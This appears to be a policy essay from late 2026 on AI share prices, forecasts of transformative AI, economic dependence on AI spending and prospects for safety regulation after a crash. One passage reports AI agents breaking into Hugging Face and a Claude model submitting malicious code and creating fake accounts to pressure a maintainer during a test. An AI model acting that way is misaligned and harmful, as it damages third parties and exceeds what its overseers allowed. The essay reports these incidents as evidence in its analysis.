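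Out of 100 possible futures, transformative AI is near in 30, and the shares halve in 12 of those. It is not near in the other 70, and the shares halve in 42 of those. The shares therefore halve in 54 futures, and transformative AI is near in 12 of them, or 22%. After the fall, the person should lower their estimate from 30% to 22%.

That is a real drop, but it leaves the estimate well above zero. To bring the estimate down to 3%, a halving would have to be about 14 times as likely if transformative AI was far away as if it was near. That is hard to believe, because Nvidia's shares lost about half their value in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

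The calculation also treats all falls alike, but the cause of a fall matters more than its size. The invented numbers below split the same 40% and 60% among four possible causes.

| Main cause of the fall | Chance if transformative AI is near | Chance if it is not | Estimate after the fall, starting from 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt and interest rates | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Competition that makes AI cheaper | 12% | 8% | 39% |
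| Weak demand | 10% | 22% | 16% |
| Stalled capability | 3% | 15% | 8% |
| Any of these | 40% | 60% | 22% |

If companies have borrowed too much and interest rates rise, their shares will fall regardless of progress in AI research, so the estimate should stay at 30%. If rivals learn to make equally good models for much less money, profits suffer but progress is faster than expected, so the estimate should go up. This is why chip shares fell after DeepSeek's release in January 2025. Weak demand should lower the estimate, but only moderately, because businesses can be slow to adopt a tool that works. Only a fall caused by models that have stopped improving comes close to justifying the public reaction that Gao predicted.

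Even professional investors can misjudge developments in AI. Leicht thought the market had overreacted to DeepSeek and underreacted to OpenAI's o-series, which showed how much better a model's answers could get when it used more computing power for reasoning. If investors missed one of the most important advances of recent years, a later change in their mood is weak evidence about the next advance.

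The same arithmetic applies to booms. In the example, if the shares do not halve, the estimate should rise from 30% to 39%. Anyone who plans to lower their estimate after a fall must, to be consistent, raise it when prices hold up. A sceptic who dismissed years of rising prices as hype cannot then present falling prices as a refutation of AGI. An advocate who cited record investment as a sign that AGI was close should likewise admit that a collapse in investment counts against that claim.

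The two changes need not cancel out. Chip stocks, for example, were still somewhat higher after their boom and bust of 2026 than before. Someone who had based their forecast entirely on chip stock prices would have ended the year slightly more confident that AGI was near, even as newspapers were calling it a bust.

A bust can also change forecasts even if everyone was right about what the technology could do. If a funding squeeze leads to a spending cut, developers have less compute and AGI may arrive later. To outsiders, an advocate who moves a forecast to a later date for this reason looks just like one who does it to avoid admitting a mistake. The best protection is to have said beforehand that the forecast assumed investment would keep growing.

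### Prices and capabilities in autumn 2026

Most causes of the fall in AI shares, such as rising interest rates and the scandal at Nvidia, provided little evidence about AI progress. The early December report of flat revenue at OpenAI is better evidence of weak demand, but competition could also explain the flat revenue, since Anthropic's revenue had risen well above OpenAI's.

People could observe AI capabilities directly, so they didn't need to infer them from share prices. In November, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On December 4, the day Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 8%, OpenAI released six papers in which one of its models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to the news site GeekRadar.

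In the worked example, a price fall is one and a half times as likely if transformative AI is far away as if it is near. Any observation that is one and a half times as likely if transformative AI is near would cancel the effect of the fall and return the estimate to 30%. AI models solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, which is surely at least that informative, even though computers can check proofs unusually easily and the models were still disappointing at some ordinary jobs.

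The warnings about misbehavior also looked better founded than a year earlier. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. In October the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during another test that July, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. In both episodes, AI systems did damaging things that nobody had asked them to do, though neither shows that AI will cause a catastrophe.

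Some commentators became more worried while prices were falling. The historian Rutger Bregman had long believed critics who called AI a con and a bubble. In mid-November, five weeks after the market's peak, Bregman (2026) wrote in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that the people warning about AI had been right for over a decade and that the critics had repeatedly been wrong. This is the opposite of what Gao predicted, although one prominent convert is weak evidence of how others reacted.

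Bregman's argument from track records also proves less than it seems to. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Bregman and Ball can each find examples, and settling the matter would require a list of forecasts that someone compiled before knowing the results. The forecasters' record is also good evidence that they are right about what AI can do, but only indirect evidence that they are right about it escaping human control.

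The left may have been giving safety advocates more of a political home, too. In September the left-wing magazine The Nation ran *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which called for fear and aggressive regulation. *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (Jarvis, 2026) recounts that after the November midterm elections, Politico credited "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates" with uniting against AI companies. Leicht had feared that populists would push safety advocates aside, but in this case they campaigned together. Jarvis objected to Politico calling the winners "AI doomers", a term he reserves for people in the industry who say their own technology could doom humanity and conclude that they should control it.

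Many sceptics did not change their minds. In early December, Salvaggio (2026) summed up the year in *Things I Read About AI in 2026* as "rogue AI that wasn't". Strom and Ball had objected in September, before American AI shares peaked, so the fall in prices cannot have caused their objections.

### Polls and false alarms

Americans were already worried about AI when prices began to fall. In July, Conti (2026) wrote in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* that their attitudes mostly ranged "from ambivalence to horror".

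| Poll | Date | Question | Result among Americans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| AP-NORC | Published October 8, 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both parties said AI development was too fast. In November, the research site Our World in Data published a comparison of five surveys, including Quinnipiac's. In all five, more people were negative than positive about AI.

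These polls cannot settle whether a bust discredits warnings. The Quinnipiac poll came before the fall, and AP-NORC published its results two days after the S&P 500's peak. The polls also measured concern about AI rather than trust in the people who warn about it. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because of their job or their children's use of chatbots, without trusting the researchers who warn about extinction. Leicht's prediction was also mainly about officials, whom these polls did not survey separately. A proper test would be to ask the same kinds of people the same questions before and after the fall, including whose warnings they believe.

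Still, the polls suggest that a sudden flip is less likely than it was in 2025. Gao was referring to people who believed in AGI because everyone around them did. A public that already dislikes AI has little enthusiasm to lose, and could easily welcome AI companies losing money and still fear what those companies build.

Advocates may have more to fear from false alarms than from a bust. On November 13, 2026, a failure in American air traffic control caused the longest nationwide halt to flights since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Many people suspected that AI was responsible. Marcus (2026), in *What could possibly go wrong?*, pointed to a report from three days earlier that the aviation regulator was introducing an AI tool for choosing flight routes across the country. Greenwood (2026), in *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, thought on the early evidence that AI was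 probably not the direct cause, and blamed the technology companies for the fact that nobody believed this.

If investigators clear the AI tool, people who blamed it will have been wrong about a specific claim, which damages credibility more directly than a fall in Nvidia's shares does. Ingram's *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?* describes a related problem, which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci raised in a 2025 talk to AI researchers when she argued that people are afraid of the wrong things. A person can agree with her and still think AI is dangerous, but every panic over the wrong danger makes people less likely to listen to warnings about the right one.

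## Whether dependence on AI spending holds back US safety regulation

One argument is that once growth, pensions and tax receipts depend on AI spending, politicians will avoid any rule that might end it, even if they believe the warnings about AI. A president who signs a strict safety law shortly before a recession will probably get the blame for the recession, while one who ignores a risk that may take years to appear can leave it to a successor. Politicians would have this incentive even if no one lobbied them.

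The claim that dependence on AI spending holds back US safety regulation could be wrong if the economy depends on AI less than politicians say, or if politicians regulate AI despite the dependence.

### The 92% figure

In September 2025, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of the year. Without that investment, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

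This investment made up just 4% of GDP, but a small part of the economy can supply most of the growth if it expands quickly while the rest barely grows. If 4% of the economy grows by 37%, that adds about 1.5% to the whole economy. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported an estimate of only 1.6% for total growth in that half-year.

Government statisticians have since raised that estimate. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 and 4% in the second, an average of about 2%. If the investment figures stayed the same, technology's share of growth would drop from 92% to a little over 70%.

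Furman himself thought the economy would still have grown without AI. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries replace very roughly half of the lost growth. Events in 2026 support this. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026) describes businesses that could not find construction workers because data-center projects had hired them, and notes that construction of other business buildings had been falling since early 2025.

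Some of the investment also had nothing to do with AI, since companies bought computers and software long before ChatGPT. Bivens calculates in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* that a somewhat broader group of technology investments added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to growth between 2007 and 2019. Only the contribution above that average can reasonably be attributed to the AI boom.

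### Subtracting imported equipment

The biggest correction is for imports. GDP counts only what a country produces, and factories abroad make most of the expensive equipment in an American data center. Suppose a company building a data center spends $70 on servers from Taiwan and $30 on American builders and suppliers. Statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $70 for imports, so GDP rises by $30. If the company cancels the project, American GDP is $30 lower, and Taiwan loses most of the other $70.

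Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen made this correction with official data in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026). They added up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for two quarters, in percentage points of annualized growth.

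| | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-related investment | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computer equipment | –0.61 | –0.45 |
| Net contribution to growth | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Growth of the whole economy | 0.2 | 2.1 |

In the fourth quarter of 2025, the contribution of AI-related investment was almost four times total growth before the correction. After the correction, it was 70% of growth, but only 0.14 percentage points. A small contribution can be a large share of growth when the economy is barely growing, so percentage points are a better measure of dependence.

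David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, wrote that May that AI had supplied 75% of US economic growth in the first quarter. *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) traces this claim to official figures showing that information-processing equipment, software and research accounted for 1.52 percentage points of the 2% growth. Soto and colleagues' net figure for the same quarter is about 35%. Their method is also rough, since it counts ordinary office computers and some electrical equipment for other industries, and leaves out any growth that comes from people using AI.

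Other estimates for 2025 are even lower. An analyst at Pantheon Macroeconomics told Fortune (2026) that AI-related sectors had contributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average growth over the first three quarters. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment for the whole year at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year*. He said much of the spending added to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea instead.

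US growth became more dependent on AI spending in 2026. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, Knightley finds that technology investment accounted for 44% of growth over the year to the second quarter, or 36% after subtracting imports, and concludes that AI supplies about a third of growth in 2026. Brown reports that the economy then grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because of AI investment. Writing about an earlier estimate in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton cautions that imports had again made AI's net contribution more modest than the investment figures suggested.

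A third of growth is a large share for one industry, but politicians cannot preserve it just by leaving AI companies alone, because investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent as much on data centers in 2027 as in 2026, they would still be spending hundreds of billions of dollars, but that spending would add nothing to growth.

Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that selling computing and AI services from new data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as building them had. They assumed that data centers would stay as busy as they were and that prices would hold. If they are right, the economy could keep depending on AI even after construction slowed, and a rule restricting the use of AI would then matter more for growth than one restricting data center construction.

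### Share prices, pensions and tax receipts

The boom also supports growth through the stock market, because people spend more when their shares rise, and seven technology companies make up about 35% of the market's value. Knightley estimates that American households' financial assets grew from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar. The $33 trillion gain would have produced about $500 billion of extra spending, or $144 billion a year, equal to 0.44% of GDP. That is a high estimate of AI's effect, since not all of the gain came from AI.

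Bivens, an economist at the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, applies the same calculation to a fall in share prices. Households own about $40 trillion of shares. If prices fell by a quarter, bringing them closer to their usual level relative to profits, households would lose $10 trillion. If they cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $200 billion less, or 0.65% of GDP. Bivens thinks a healthy economy could probably absorb that without a recession. If investment fell at the same time, the total loss would be close to 1% of GDP, which he considers near the threshold for a recession.

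A bust as deep as the dot-com crash would be worse. Ramzanali cites an estimate that it could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth. By Bivens's rule, spending would then fall by $400 billion, or 1.3% of GDP, before counting any loss of investment. The fall of autumn 2026 was much smaller, with the S&P 500 down 11.6% by November 20. That would take about $4.6 trillion from the same $40 trillion and eventually reduce spending by about $93 billion. Brown reports that consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, stalled in October and that people saved more. A loss of wealth would have these effects, but one month of data is too little to establish the cause.

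These effects matter to politicians only if voters notice them, and the gains have gone to a minority. According to Knightley, the richest fifth of households by income hold 72% of American wealth and the bottom three-fifths hold 15%. Baker calculates that total pay rose only 0.9% after inflation over the year to the third quarter. Sacks argued in May that AI might be unpopular in polls but economic growth was popular. Voters whose pay has hardly risen may not feel they are getting much of that growth.

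Voters would notice losses in their retirement savings. Ramzanali recalls that seven in ten 401(k)s, the retirement accounts many American employers offer, lost at least a fifth of their value in the dot-com bust. A politician could reasonably fear those voters even if few had felt richer during the boom.

Tax receipts depend on AI most clearly in California, which taxes investment gains as ordinary income. In November 2025 the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office attributed strong income-tax receipts largely to enthusiasm for AI, which had raised share prices and technology workers' pay. This dependence did not stop California from passing one of the country's first laws on catastrophic AI risk. The law, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It was milder than a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed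 a year earlier, so dependence may have influenced its content.

### The backstop and the bailout

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help pay for its computing. She described the government's possible role as "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Under such a guarantee, taxpayers would have to repay lenders if OpenAI could not.

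Friar withdrew the remark that evening, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day Sacks wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He reasoned that the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, although it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

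Less than three weeks later, Sacks warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that it accounted for about half of economic growth, and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." Asianet Newsable reported that when some readers took this as support for a bailout, he replied that he had already opposed one and did not think one was needed.

The two positions are compatible. An official who wants the boom to continue can let one company fail if its rivals take over its business, but a strict rule would apply to all of them at once. Sacks's refusal of a bailout is therefore weak evidence of how he would treat regulation. Refusing was also easy while AI shares were near record highs.

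He later linked growth to regulation directly. According to Bove, he told technology leaders and legislators in his last months as adviser that slowing AI would damage economic growth. In May, after leaving the post, he wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". Even his own figure falls far short of supporting that claim. If AI supplied 75% of growth and that contribution disappeared, the economy would still grow, but more slowly. It would shrink only if spending fell or the losses spread.

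### Federal decisions during the boom

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, months before anyone reported that AI was holding up the economy. The administration's dislike of AI rules therefore came before the economic dependence on AI that is said to explain it. Later decisions are a better test of whether AI-driven growth strengthened that dislike.

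| Decision | Main justification | Effect on AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senate removes a ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | States' power to protect residents | Against what many of them wanted |
| Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Growth and rivalry with other countries | Favorable |
| Executive order on early access to models, June 2026 | Security | A voluntary burden |
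| Forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Security | Costly for Anthropic |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Safety | Voluntary commitments |

The justifications are simplified, since officials usually gave more than one. Economic growth featured most in the campaign against state laws. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Trump tried again in November, writing that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine", and asked for a single federal standard. When Congress did not pass one, he signed an order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

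Sacks also cited rivalry with China to justify the same policy. In January 2026 he worried that with 1,200 different state AI laws "we could lose the AI race", Fortune reported. Concern about either growth or China could lead officials to oppose state laws, so it is impossible to tell from the campaign against those laws which mattered more.

The government's decisions in June 2026 are more useful evidence because growth and security favored different choices. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore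 them until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In an October analysis, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

The US government took a leading developer's best products off the market for nearly three weeks, which shows that it does not always put AI revenue first. According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), executives who had donated heavily to Trump in the hope of avoiding regulation told Politico that this ad hoc approach was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. They now wanted formal rules.

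The case is less clear than it looks because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and officials may have been more willing to hurt Anthropic than a company they liked. That dispute would not explain the request to OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, had donated to Trump's political operation.

The timing also counts against the claim. By Soto and colleagues' figures, AI's net contribution to growth rose about fivefold between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. If dependence were the main influence on policy, the administration should have become more cautious about interfering with AI companies. Instead, within months it interfered more than ever before. The models had also become more dangerous, which evidently influenced policy more than dependence did.

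In September the White House returned to voluntary measures. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, and Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to deadlines for forming safety teams and hiring outside auditors, though no law requires either. The voluntary approach fits a weaker version of the claim, in which dependence on AI makes officials prefer measures they can quickly reverse but doesn't stop them from acting. It also fits Trump's preference for making deals with companies and keeping his options open.

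### Which safety rules would threaten growth

Most of the safety rules that American legislators have passed or seriously considered would cost very little compared with the AI build-out. If a law made ten developers each spend $200 million a year on outside testing, security and audits, the total of $2 billion would be less than 0.3% of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. Even a politician who cared only about growth would have little reason to oppose it.

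A mandatory 30-day review before each release would cost more, since developers would lose a month of sales from their newest model. They could still sell the previous one, and the data centers would stay in use. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, just after the forced withdrawal.

The claim that dependence on AI spending holds back regulation is most plausible for rules that would threaten that spending. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a moratorium on data-center construction, and a strict limit on the computing power developers may use for training would remove much of the reason to build data centers. No such federal rule has come close to passing, so nobody knows whether economic dependence would stop one. In 2026, a legislator could also have opposed a moratorium for fear of China, or because the dangers seemed too uncertain to justify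 the cost.

Politicians can still overestimate the cost of a rule. If they believe that AI supplies three-quarters of growth and that any regulation might end the boom, they may reject a cheap audit requirement as if it were a moratorium. Sacks and Trump both described regulation roughly this way. The belief that the economy depends on AI could therefore hold back safety rules more than the actual dependence does. A more accurate estimate of AI's contribution might weaken that belief.

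### Lobbying, ideology and China

Lobbying would produce many of the same decisions even if AI added nothing to growth. In August 2025, a super PAC called Leading the Future launched to discourage politicians from regulating AI. Super PACs are campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future had over $100 million in backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Brockman.

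By mid-October 2026 the group and its affiliates had spent only $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left. Together these make up about half of the original backing, so the rest either never arrived or went to other costs. Brockman had canceled a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested, and Conway said through a representative that he regretted giving anything.

Leading the Future's largest fight also gained it little. It spent $8.2 million opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

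On the other side, a safety group called Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending in October, and Public First gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a California legislator who has long worked on AI safety. Anthropic backs Public First, so AI industry money was funding both sides. Hashim's judgment of Leading the Future warrants some caution because his publication, Transformer, had helped set off the protests at OpenAI, but the spending totals come from official filings.

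Leading the Future's failures are evidence that money alone could not make opposition to AI rules popular. They are weaker evidence about lobbying in general, because companies can influence an administration through private meetings and appointments without winning elections, and Sacks was a technology investor. Still, the donors who helped elect Trump could not prevent the measures of June 2026.

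Ideology explains the administration's first decisions better than dependence on AI spending does, since Trump had promised to deregulate AI before he took office. But it explains the Senate vote poorly, because nearly every Republican senator voted to let states keep their AI laws, even though most of them favor light regulation. Many conservatives also think that states should make their own laws, and some wanted to protect children and musicians from AI companies.

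Rivalry with China can explain decisions both for and against regulation. An official who fears losing the race may oppose state laws that slow American companies, and may also use export controls to keep a dangerous model away from foreign users. Concern for growth can explain only the opposition to state laws. National security therefore explains federal policy as a whole between 2025 and September 2026 better than economic dependence does, although officials cited growth whenever it supported what they already wanted to do.

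## Whether a crash would open the way to stronger AI rules

If politicians have hesitated to regulate AI partly because they credit it with economic growth, a crash would remove that reason. It might also leave AI companies with less money for lobbying and make many more people angry at them. Some campaigners and policy experts have therefore planned for the months after a crash. Congress has passed large reforms after financial disasters, but those mostly concerned finance, and an AI law with the same focus could leave out catastrophic risk.

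### Ellen's case for preparing early

Remmelt Ellen helps run AI Safety Camp, a research training program, and has worked with the protest group Stop AI. He thinks the period after a crash would be the best opportunity to win enforceable restrictions on AI, apart from an accident that caused or nearly caused a catastrophe. He expects that executives would be busy saving their companies and have less money for political campaigns, and that journalists would turn against them. Artists, environmentalists, badly paid workers and people fighting deepfakes already have grievances against the industry. Ellen hopes that together they could win restrictions that none of them could win alone.

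In April 2025, Ellen warned in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that safety advocates would miss the chance a crash would give them to push for stronger AI rules. Many had taken positions advising companies and governments on the assumption that AI would soon be very powerful, which officials would find harder to believe after a crash. Few had experience with coalition building or civil disobedience. He thought it would be worse to wait for an AI disaster, because nobody knows when one will come, and models able to cause one would already be dangerous. Movements take years to build, so he wanted donors to fund existing groups early, including groups that dislike each other.

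In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (2024), Ellen had asked other effective altruists about their plans. One suggested using the lull in lobbying to pass controls on large models and agree on international treaties. Ellen's own list included compute limits, restrictions on collecting data from the web, worker protections and product liability. He also favored premarket approval, which would require a developer to state a model's purpose and have independent auditors check its safety tests before selling it.

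Compute limits and premarket approval would directly restrict the most dangerous models. Liability would do less, because a company can't pay out more than it has. A developer with $2 billion left would lose the same amount from a $200 billion disaster as from a $2 billion one. The threat of lawsuits would therefore be weakest just after a crash, unless the law also required insurance. Worker protections and limits on data collection would help the people they are meant for, but a determined developer could comply with both and still build a dangerous model.

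Ellen concedes that rules aimed specifically at AGI would be harder to pass after a crash, because the public would doubt that AGI was possible. He hopes that enough ordinary restrictions would make general-purpose models too difficult to sell. But his allies may stop once they have what they want. For example, a music publisher that wins licensing fees from AI companies has a reason to want those companies to survive.

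He also thinks a crash confined to AI would be more useful than a general one, because a recession makes it harder for campaigners to raise money and leaves working people less time to protest.

### Ellen's forecasts and his bet

Ellen has changed his mind several times about how likely a crash is. In 2024 he put the chance at over 80%, raised it to over 90%, then lowered it to about 80% in November, partly because the incoming Trump administration had close ties to technology investors. In February 2025 he guessed 40% for that year alone, though he later said he didn't have a precise definition in mind.

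That May he made a bet with Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader, on terms they published in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (2025). Ellen would receive $25,000 if the AI market crashed by the end of 2026 and pay $5,000 if it did not. A crash meant that at least two of these things happened:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
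- Nvidia's data-center revenue was below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Ellen first thought he had a one-in-four chance of winning. Eleven days later he cut his estimate to one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250. A reader of the same post on the forum LessWrong worked out that by early 2026 both developers had earned too much for Ellen to win, and Abramovitch asked for his money.

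Losing the bet does not refute Ellen's political argument, because he expected investors to pull out while most customers kept paying. He had wanted to bet on investment figures, but Abramovitch objected that interest rates or tariffs could move those. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 met none of the agreed conditions. The bet still exposes a problem with Ellen's argument, because companies that keep their customers also keep some money for lobbying. The kind of crash he considers most likely would therefore weaken them less than his strategy requires.

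### Ramzanali's plan for Congress

Ramzanali also wants legislators to prepare before a crash, because he thinks Congress will otherwise settle for whatever it can pass quickly. His March 2026 plan is much more detailed than Ellen's and is mainly about economics.

| Proposal | Main purpose | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban circular share investments if they help cause the crash, and make companies disclose data-center debts | Financial stability | Small, though developers might raise less money |
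| Prosecute fraud | Honest markets | Very small |
| Buy failed data centers for a public cloud | Competition and research | Could raise or lower it |
| Expand unemployment benefits and hire laid-off technology workers for public projects | Jobs | Small, though governments would gain technical staff |
| Separate AI developers from owners of data centers and chip businesses | Competition and financial stability | Could raise or lower it |
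| Make cloud companies check who their customers are | National security | Lowers it |
| Create a regulator for privacy, competition and transparency | Competition and consumer protection | Small unless Congress adds safety powers |
| Ban advertising, prices and wages based on surveillance | Consumer and worker protection | Very small |

Separating developers from data centers would change the industry most. Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud and its chip division, Microsoft would spin off Azure, and Nvidia would give up its stakes in AI developers. Developers could still rent computing power, as The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* points out. Ramzanali models the proposal on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banks from investment banks.

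A cloud company with no stake in a developer would have less reason to subsidize its training runs, which might slow progress. It would also lose less by cutting off a developer that behaved recklessly. But breaking up the largest companies could create more competitors and speed up the race between them.

For the public cloud, Ramzanali suggests that national laboratories buy data centers from bankrupt neoclouds at a steep discount and let researchers use them. Academic safety researchers would benefit. But if the government kept thousands of chips running that would otherwise stand idle, it would undo part of any slowdown, unless it banned using them to train frontier models.

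If cloud companies had to check their customers, they could more easily stop criminals or hostile states from renting large amounts of computing power. Ramzanali would also require cloud companies and AI developers to treat customers equally. This rule is meant to stop companies from favoring their own products, but if badly drafted, it could make it harder for a developer to refuse someone it suspected of planning a cyberattack.

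The new regulator might eventually matter more for safety than the table suggests. Once it has engineers and the power to demand documents, Congress could amend one law to have it test models, which is easier than creating a new agency.

Ramzanali does not present his plan as protection against catastrophe. He lists terrorism that uses AI to design biological weapons among the crises that need separate plans.

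### What Congress did after earlier crashes

| Law | Crisis | Time from crisis to law | Ideas that already existed | Main target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securities Act (1933) and Securities Exchange Act (1934) | Stock market crash, October 1929 | 3 years 7 months and 4 years 7 months | State securities laws, British company law | Misleading share sales, market manipulation |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | 8 months | A regulator's proposal in 2000 to limit auditors' consulting work | False company accounts |
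| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Failure of the bank Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | 22 months | A 2007 proposal for a consumer agency, a Treasury plan from March 2008 | Banks, derivatives, consumer lending |

The laws of 1933 and 1934 took so long mainly because they had to wait for a new president. Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933 and signed the Securities Act less than three months later. Its drafters borrowed from British law, which already required companies to tell investors what they were buying. The two acts dealt with real abuses of the 1920s. Borrowing to buy shares had made the crash worse, and the 1934 act let the Federal Reserve limit it.

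Sarbanes-Oxley passed quickly because a second scandal followed Enron. The House had approved a version in April 2002, but the effort was losing momentum until the telecom company WorldCom admitted in June that it had hidden nearly $4 billion of expenses. President Bush signed the final bill five weeks later, after only three members of Congress voted against it. The law made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and created a body to oversee auditors. It was a sensible response to Enron, but it did nothing about the excessive investment in fiber and internet companies that had caused most of the losses in the dot-com bust. After an AI bust, Congress could similarly make Nvidia describe its guarantees more clearly without regulating AI models.

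Ramzanali regards Dodd-Frank as a warning about haste, because the largest banks are now bigger than before 2008 and the government still rescued Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. But Congress spent nearly three times as long on Dodd-Frank as on Sarbanes-Oxley. The law's consumer agency is a more encouraging precedent for people with a proposal ready. In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, suggested an agency to police mortgages and credit cards, and the crisis gave Congress a reason to create it. Legislators also added a rule to Dodd-Frank about minerals from central Africa, which had nothing to do with the crisis. AI safety advocates with a finished draft might likewise get it into a large bill about something else.

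These precedents make reform look more likely than it is, because each ended in a law. Congress passed nothing comparable after the stock market crash of 1987. It also passed no major crypto law in the two years after FTX collapsed, while the industry recovered and spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections. In 2025 Congress finally passed a law that the industry wanted, on digital tokens tied to the dollar. A bust confined to AI could also lead to no major law for years, or to one the industry wants.

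### Recessions, anger and future dangers

The precedents only partly support the objection that governments protect growth in a recession rather than pass stronger rules. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and unemployment was above 9% when President Obama signed Dodd-Frank. Legislators evidently will regulate an industry during a downturn if they blame the industry for it.

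Rules against future dangers may be harder to pass. In June 2009, during the same recession, the House approved a bill to limit greenhouse-gas emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. Opponents argued that it would destroy jobs, though it also faced resistance from coal states and competed with health care for senators' time. Catastrophic AI risk resembles climate change in that most of the harm has not happened yet. Ellen admits that it would also look less urgent if a crash persuaded people that AI had failed.

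Anger can produce rules that don't address the dangers of AI models. People who have lost their savings want prosecutions, and people whose electricity bills have risen want fewer data centers. Both demands may be fair, but meeting them would not require anyone to test whether a model can hack into a bank.

### Safety conditions on a bailout

A bailout could also make the state less willing to regulate. Suppose the government received 10% of a developer worth $300 billion in return for rescuing it. A safety rule that cut the developer's value by 10% would cost taxpayers $3 billion. Ramzanali opposes bailouts, but he says any relief should come with public benefits such as equity stakes, which would create this conflict. He does not propose safety conditions.

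A government could attach safety conditions to a rescue of an AI developer. In 2020 Congress helped airlines pay their staff during the pandemic, on condition that they laid nobody off for six months and suspended dividends and share buybacks. An AI developer could be required to allow outside testing before each release, report serious incidents promptly and reserve a fixed share of compute for safety research. A company about to run out of cash would probably accept such terms, even if it would otherwise fight them for years.

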